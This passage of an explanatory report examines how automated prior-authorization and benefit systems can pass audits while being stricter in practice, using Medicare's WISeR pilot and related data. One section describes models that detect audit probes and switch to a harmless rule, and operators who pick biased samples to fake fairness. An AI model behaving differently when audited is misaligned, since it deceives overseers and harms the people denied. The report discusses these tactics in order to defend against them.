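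A second reviewer removes most of these false findings. The auditor can either count a violation only when both reviewers agree, or send the files they disagree on to a third reviewer, whose vote decides.

| Method | Violations found, out of 50 | Correct denials counted as violations, out of 950 | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 76 | 11.6% |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 32 | 6 | 3.8% |
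| Two reviewers, with a third to break ties | 45 | 17 | 6.2% |

Requiring two reviewers to agree gives an estimated violation rate about 1.2 percentage points below the true 5%, and adding a tie-breaker gives one about 1.2 points above it. The tie-breaker raises the number of real violations found from 32 to 45 and reads only about 156 files. These results assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice, a file that confuses one reviewer is likely to confuse the others, so extra reviewers help less than they do in the table. Reviewers should at least record their answers separately before discussing them, or the most confident reviewer may decide for all three.

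The inspector general's procedure was closer to the second method, because a finding of "necessary" needed a panel's agreement while one physician's finding of "unnecessary" was final. This protects insurers from false findings of a violation but misses some violations, so the 13% may be too low. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for this bias. Every file in the study was a denial, so the reviewers knew what the insurer had decided. An auditor could mix in approved files and hide the insurer's decision.

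The other remedy is a margin that the auditor and the insurer agree on before the review starts. With one reviewer per file, the natural margin is the 8% that an insurer without violations would score. The auditor can estimate it by adding unmarked denials that a larger panel has already found correct. In a sample of 400 denials, a compliant insurer would have 32 reported violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. An insurer with a measured rate of 11.6% would have 46, a count that a compliant insurer would reach by chance only about 1% of the time. In a sample of 100, the counts are 8 and 12, and a compliant insurer would reach 12 about 10% of the time, so the smaller sample is much less able to distinguish the two insurers.

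If the auditor knows both error rates, the true rate can be worked out from the measured one:

(11.6% − 8%) / (80% − 8%) = 5%.

The estimated violation rate depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers would approve 8% of correctly denied requests. If they would in fact approve 11%, the same measured rate implies a true violation rate below 1%. An auditor who expects few violations therefore needs to measure the reviewers' errors almost as carefully as the insurer's.

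Some would instead set the margin at the rate at which experienced officials overturn one another's denials. A system within that margin is no stricter than another official would be, and arguably no more can be required under a reference based on human judgement. Either way, the margin limits how often the system may be stricter than the reference, rather than forbidding it in every case. A patient whose denial the panel finds wrong still has a claim to the care, even if the insurer's overall rate is within the margin.

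### Why yearly percentages can't verify the bound

Medicaid and Medicare Advantage plans must now publish their approval and denial percentages each year, averaged over all services. Under 42 CFR 438.210(f), Medicaid plans must report standard and urgent requests separately and include the share approved after appeal and the response times. The requirement doesn't cover drugs.

A per-case bound compares two decisions on the same request, and these percentages describe only one of them. In the 1,000-request example, the new system denies 170 requests. Anywhere from none to all 170 could be violations, and knowing that the reference approves 80% of requests wouldn't narrow the range. For Medicare Advantage, even the reference's approval rate is missing, because traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorization.

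A denial rate across all services can hide a large increase for one of them. Suppose a plan receives 10,000 requests a year, 100 of them for long-term hospitals. If it raises its denial rate for those from 42% (the rate at the 16 smaller insurers) to 80% (the rate at CVS), its overall denial rate rises by less than 0.4 percentage points.

The first published figures, for 2025, are hard to use even as averages. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found average denial rates for standard requests of 12% in Medicare Advantage and 14% in Medicaid managed care. Insurers don't have to publish the number of requests, so KFF weighted the figures by membership. UnitedHealth's weighted denial rate for standard requests in Medicare Advantage was 17%. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved*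 (2026) had earlier quoted a 95% approval rate from the company's website. The two figures may cover different requests, and outsiders can't reconcile them without counts. Readers also can't tell whether "0% approved after appeal" means that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

CMS (2026) has proposed requiring the counts. That would fix the averages, but the proposal doesn't require a breakdown by service.

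### What request-level data would add

The inspector general therefore wants CMS to collect a record of every request, including the type of service and any contractor involved, which CMS has never had. In its replies to public comments on a plan to collect such data, CMS acknowledged that it had no denial data for specific services and did not know which services required prior authorization. CMS reviews samples of denials in its regular audits but, according to the 2022 study, doesn't calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

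*Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025) invited insurers to join a voluntary pilot of the data collection in 2026, with the first data due late that year. It said CMS expected to extend the collection to all plans in 2027. Each record will give the service, diagnosis, dates, decision and main reason for a denial. It will also show whether the plan applied its own coverage criteria, whether an outside company took part, and whether the reviewer was a physician. A case number will link each appeal to the original decision.

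These records still won't reveal violations by themselves, because they contain no medical notes and don't identify the internal criterion the plan applied. Several commenters asked for a field showing whether artificial intelligence was used, and CMS said only that it would consider this later. But auditors can use the records as a complete list to sample from. They could draw 300 nursing-facility denials in which a particular contractor applied a plan's own criteria, and send those files to physicians. They could also sample requests from nursing-home residents, since insurers denied 40% of those and 11% of everyone else's.

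Without such a list, outsiders depend on what insurers choose to examine. UnitedHealth published a review of its medical policies in November 2026. The review found minor problems in how the company writes its criteria, but Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that it did not look at how staff apply them. Such a review can catch a rule that demands an x-ray before every CT scan, but not a reviewer who overlooks a document in the file.

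CMS neither accepted nor rejected the 2026 recommendations. The inspector general's website still lists the call for request-level data as unimplemented, with an update due on December 7, 2026. KFF doesn't expect the new data to be available for several years.

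## How can a system pass the check and still be stricter in practice?

Replay covers only the decisions and facts in the log. A system can therefore pass it and still be stricter if people give up before they get a decision, wait months for an approval, or receive only part of what they asked for. It can also pass if somebody records the facts less favourably before the reference runs on them, or if auditors see a different system from the one that decides real cases. The reference itself can also become stricter over time, because each small tightening can become the standard for the next.

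### The WISeR pilot

In January 2026 CMS began testing a new review process for 13 services in traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services the agency considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for slow-healing wounds. It runs until the end of 2031 and is one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

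In each state, a private company does the reviews, and CMS encourages it to use AI. A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Such reviews used to be rare. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, cites an earlier finding that fewer than 1% of Medicare claims received a manual review.

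WISeR leaves the written coverage rules unchanged. It requires a licensed clinician to confirm every refusal, as California's insurance law does, but doesn't require this for approvals. On paper, then, it can't be stricter than the rules it applies.

However, CMS pays the companies for refusals and not for approvals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refusal on Medicare's average spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims are paid the cost of their reviews, so they earn nothing extra for a refusal.

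CMS argues that the design discourages wrong refusals. A company earns nothing from a refusal that a doctor gets reversed, and it can earn at most one payment per patient for each service. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for every review. CMS also audits the decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

These safeguards reduce what the company gains from refusals that doctors challenge, but it keeps its payment for refusals that nobody challenges. Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands, and it wrongly refuses 100 requests. If doctors get 80 of the refusals reversed, the company earns $2,000. If a confusing website makes half of those doctors give up, it earns $6,000 and has fewer resubmissions to review. The quality adjustment barely changes this, because low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%,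 according to EFF, a digital-rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of CMS records through a lawsuit.

According to the same records, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. Results seem better in Texas, where the company says it approves most online requests in real time, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. None of these figures shows how many refusals broke Medicare's written rules. To find out, an auditor would have to send a random sample of refusals to independent doctors, as the inspector general did for Medicare Advantage.

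### Requests that never reach a decision

A system can become stricter by asking for more proof. Suppose the housing agency starts requiring six months of payslips instead of one. A household that has an income below the limit but has lost two of the payslips gets no benefit, and the log records an incomplete application instead of a denial. An auditor who reruns the reference policy only on denials never sees the file. The inspector general's 2022 study found a similar problem in Medicare Advantage, where insurers demanded documents they already had or didn't need.

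Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company may refuse a request for technical errors. It may also dismiss one without considering whether the patient needs the care, for example because a billing number is missing. Some dismissals are harmless, such as when a doctor sends the request to the wrong state's company. Others make a patient who meets Medicare's rules wait until the doctor's office submits the request again.

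The remedy is to make the list of required documents part of the reference policy, so that a refusal for lack of any other document counts as a violation. Auditors should also sample dismissed, incomplete and withdrawn files along with the denials, and a shared case number should link each new request to the original. Olsen (2026) reports in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democrats in Congress have asked CMS for more data on the pilot.

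People who never apply leave no record to replay. Suppose a longer form cuts applications for housing benefit from 1,000 to 900, and the reference would approve 80% of applicants with either form. The new system approves the same 720 of the 900 applicants as the reference would. Replay shows no violations and the approval rate is still 80%, but 80 households that would have received the benefit under the old form get nothing.

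*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) gives an example of this. A 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma drives two and a half hours each quarter for a spinal injection. On his February trip, he learned that he now needed approval first, so he had to come back about a month later. His clinic then wanted him to make a third trip to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

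An auditor can detect this kind of strictness by counting how many people receive a service and comparing the trend with places where the process didn't change. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University did this for WISeR, using electronic health records from two years before launch to six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop* reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15% compared with the trend in other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not decline, so the new process probably caused the drop.

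The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, which suggests that start-up problems or unfamiliar paperwork caused part of it. The effect on the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. These figures combine refusals, delays and requests that doctors never made, and the study can't show whether patients needed the care they didn't get.

### Late and partial approvals

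If a log keeps only final decisions, an approval that takes two months looks the same in a replay as one that takes a day. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, describes a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime, he couldn't drive or leave the house.

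CMS expects an answer within three days. In the University of Washington's medical system, answers took 15 to 20 days on average, according to Senator Cantwell's report. The report also includes a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks. Cantwell opposes the pilot and the hospitals bear some of its costs, so both have a reason to stress the worst results.

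CMS's own letters confirm backlogs, though. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the agency wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. The company there took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care.

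Ohio's experience suggests that even a system that refuses nobody can cause delays. About a month before the launch, the state's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. A system that approves every request can't violate the per-case bound on decisions. It isn't clear how long the automatic approvals lasted, but by March one doctor's office reported waiting more than a month and a half for the tracking number that goes on the bill.

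An agency can prevent this by logging the time of the original request and treating the wait as part of the outcome. It can also set a deadline after which a request counts as approved. The deadline might lead a company to refuse doubtful requests on the last day, so auditors should take extra samples from those refusals.

Partial approvals are easy to miss if the log has only one field for the decision. Since April 2026 a WISeR company has been able to approve some of the billing codes in a request and refuse others. CMS's guide gives the example of two codes for applying a skin substitute, one for the first 25 square centimetres of a wound and one for each further 25. A company that approves only the first code approves treatment for only part of a large wound, and it can earn a payment for the code it refused. The log should record what the doctor requested and what the company approved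 for each code, and when the approval expires, which for WISeR is after 120 days.

### Changing the facts before the reference sees them

The reference policy can only use the facts it receives. Suppose it approves households with incomes below 1,800, and the agency introduces software that calculates income from bank statements. The software counts a transfer from savings as earnings, so it records 1,850 for a household that earns 1,750. Using that figure, the new system and the reference policy both deny the claim, so replay finds no violation, even if the log is tamper-evident.

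Language models that summarise medical records could cause the same problem. If a patient can have an operation only after a course of physiotherapy has failed, and the summary leaves out that failed course, the system will refuse the operation. The reference policy will refuse it too if it is applied to the same summary.

To prevent this, the agency should freeze both the reference policy and the old method of recording facts, and keep the original documents. The auditor can then take a random sample of files, apply the old method to their documents, and run the reference policy on the results. Checking the distribution of recorded facts takes less work. If the number of incomes recorded just above 1,800 jumps in the week the software arrives, the auditor should read those files first. The receipts suggested earlier for applicants would also help if the agency sent them before deciding.

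### Behaving differently when audited

A system can also recognise an audit and behave better during it. In the best-known case, exposed in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a similar system to deceive two popular tools for explaining a model's decisions. These tools repeatedly change a few details of a file and measure how the model's output changes. The altered files look slightly unnatural, so a second model can learn to detect them. The researchers' system discriminated in its real decisions, for example by using race alone, but switched to a harmless rule whenever it detected an altered file. The tools then often gave an irrelevant feature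 as the main reason for its decisions.

An operator can also leave the system unchanged and manipulate the evidence. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020), Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed how to pick a sample of real records that makes unfair decisions look fair while still resembling the full data. Standard statistical tests had difficulty distinguishing this sample from a random one. In the 1,000-request example, the reference policy also denies 150 of the 170 requests that the new system denies. If the agency itself chooses the 60 audit files, it can take them all from those 150 and still match the incomes and household sizes of the full set.

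Auditors should therefore draw the sample themselves, from a complete list that the agency can no longer change. Replay already prevents the kind of switch that Slack and colleagues built, because it uses the decisions that real applicants received rather than the system's answers to test files. If auditors need test files, they should copy real applications, make small, plausible changes, and submit the copies through the ordinary channel.

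Human reviewers can change their behaviour too. If an agency knows that auditors will examine the first week of June, its staff can be generous that week. Auditors can prevent this by choosing a past week at random.

### When traditional Medicare is the reference

WISeR also affects patients outside the pilot, because Medicare Advantage plans may not use stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. The health department told GAO that WISeR changes no eligibility, coverage or payment requirements. If the reference is the written criteria, the department is right, and Medicare Advantage plans remain bound by the same rules as before.

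GAO looked at the process instead. The pilot transfers decisions to companies that use new technology and earn money by reducing spending, and GAO concluded this could change which claims Medicare pays. It decided in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. GAO made no finding that wrong refusals had increased, because the legal test concerns only possible effects.

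If the reference is what traditional Medicare actually pays for, it has probably become stricter in the six pilot states. A private plan that refuses a spinal injection in Ohio could argue that traditional Medicare would have refused it too, an argument it could not make in Michigan, which is outside the pilot. Patients in the pilot states also can no longer avoid prior authorization for these services by choosing traditional Medicare.

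Regulators could prevent this loosening of the bound by defining the reference as the written criteria together with the process in force on a fixed date, including the required documents and the usual waiting time. By that standard, WISeR is stricter than Medicare was in 2025 for any patient who meets the written criteria but waits longer or gives up.

WISeR partly restores the old process by exempting some providers. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) describes a one-year exemption for providers who get at least 80% of their requests approved. The exemption helps their patients, but a doctor whose approval rate is close to 80% may avoid making doubtful requests, and the patients those requests would have been for won't appear in any log.

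Congress has not stopped the pilot. Hanson reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, and a House spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding stalled.

### A lenient-only tool in judges' hands

Virginia's sentencing system shows how a tool that recommends only leniency can lead to harsher decisions. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of non-violent crimes such as theft, fraud and drug offences, for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of them to alternatives such as probation. The tool recommended an alternative for defendants who scored below a cutoff and left the guideline recommendation in place for the rest. It therefore never recommended a harsher sentence than the guidelines did, and judges were free to ignore it.

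In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac found that the scores led to shorter sentences for defendants with low scores and longer sentences for those with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges were also systematically lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy.

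An auditor who compared the tool's recommendations with the guidelines would find no violations. But if the reference is what judges would have done without the tool, judges were stricter on average with defendants who had high scores. We can't tell from the study which individuals received a longer sentence because of their score.

Canada's visa department faces the same risk when an officer guesses that the software did not approve an application. Hiding the score helps only partly, because a judge who knows that the tool assesses every eligible defendant can infer a high score from a missing recommendation. Virginia could weaken that inference by withholding some recommendations at random, but then some low-risk people would go to prison to protect the others. It would be safer to let the tool divert low-risk defendants before the judge sees the file, and compare the sentences the remaining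 defendants receive with those in courts that don't use the tool.

### Updating or freezing the reference

Agencies often update a reference policy to match current practice. These updates can make the reference stricter only if the check allows or misses some violations, because a system that fully satisfies the per-case bound approves everything its predecessor approved.

Suppose the agency tolerates the loss of 1% of the reference's approvals each year and then adopts that year's system as the next reference. After ten years, only about 723 of the 800 households approved at the start would still qualify (800 × 0.99¹⁰), even though each system passed its annual check. A bound on the average approval rate allows households to lose benefits faster. If each new system denies 20 households that its predecessor approved and approves 20 others, the approval rate stays the same, but up to 200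 of the original 800 can lose their benefit in ten years.

Freezing the reference prevents this but preserves its mistakes. A frozen rule can also become stricter without any change to its wording. With inflation at 3% a year, an income limit of 1,800 is worth only about 1,340 in today's money after ten years, so households whose pay only keeps up with prices can lose their benefit. A frozen list of treatments also leaves out any invented later.

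| Arrangement | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed version | Prevents gradual tightening | Keeps old errors and becomes outdated |
| Dated updates | Allows corrections, and auditors can apply the version in force on the day of each decision | Each decision can pass while the updates themselves become stricter |
| Separate approval of any tightening | Lets lenient corrections take effect quickly and makes stricter ones visible | Takes longer, and somebody must first detect the tightening |

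The last two work best together. The agency dates each version and compares it with the previous one before it takes effect, using a solver for written rules or a replay on old files for a model. Changes that only add approvals can go ahead, subject to the agency's ordinary checks on spending. If a change makes any case worse off, someone who doesn't gain from denials must approve it after seeing how many people would lose and why. The agency should also compare each version with the original, because a 1% loss may seem acceptable each year but can add up to an unacceptable loss of nearly 10% over ten years.

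This approval has to cover changes to the process as well as the rules. WISeR did not change the written criteria, so an agency that compared only those criteria would have allowed it without a separate decision.
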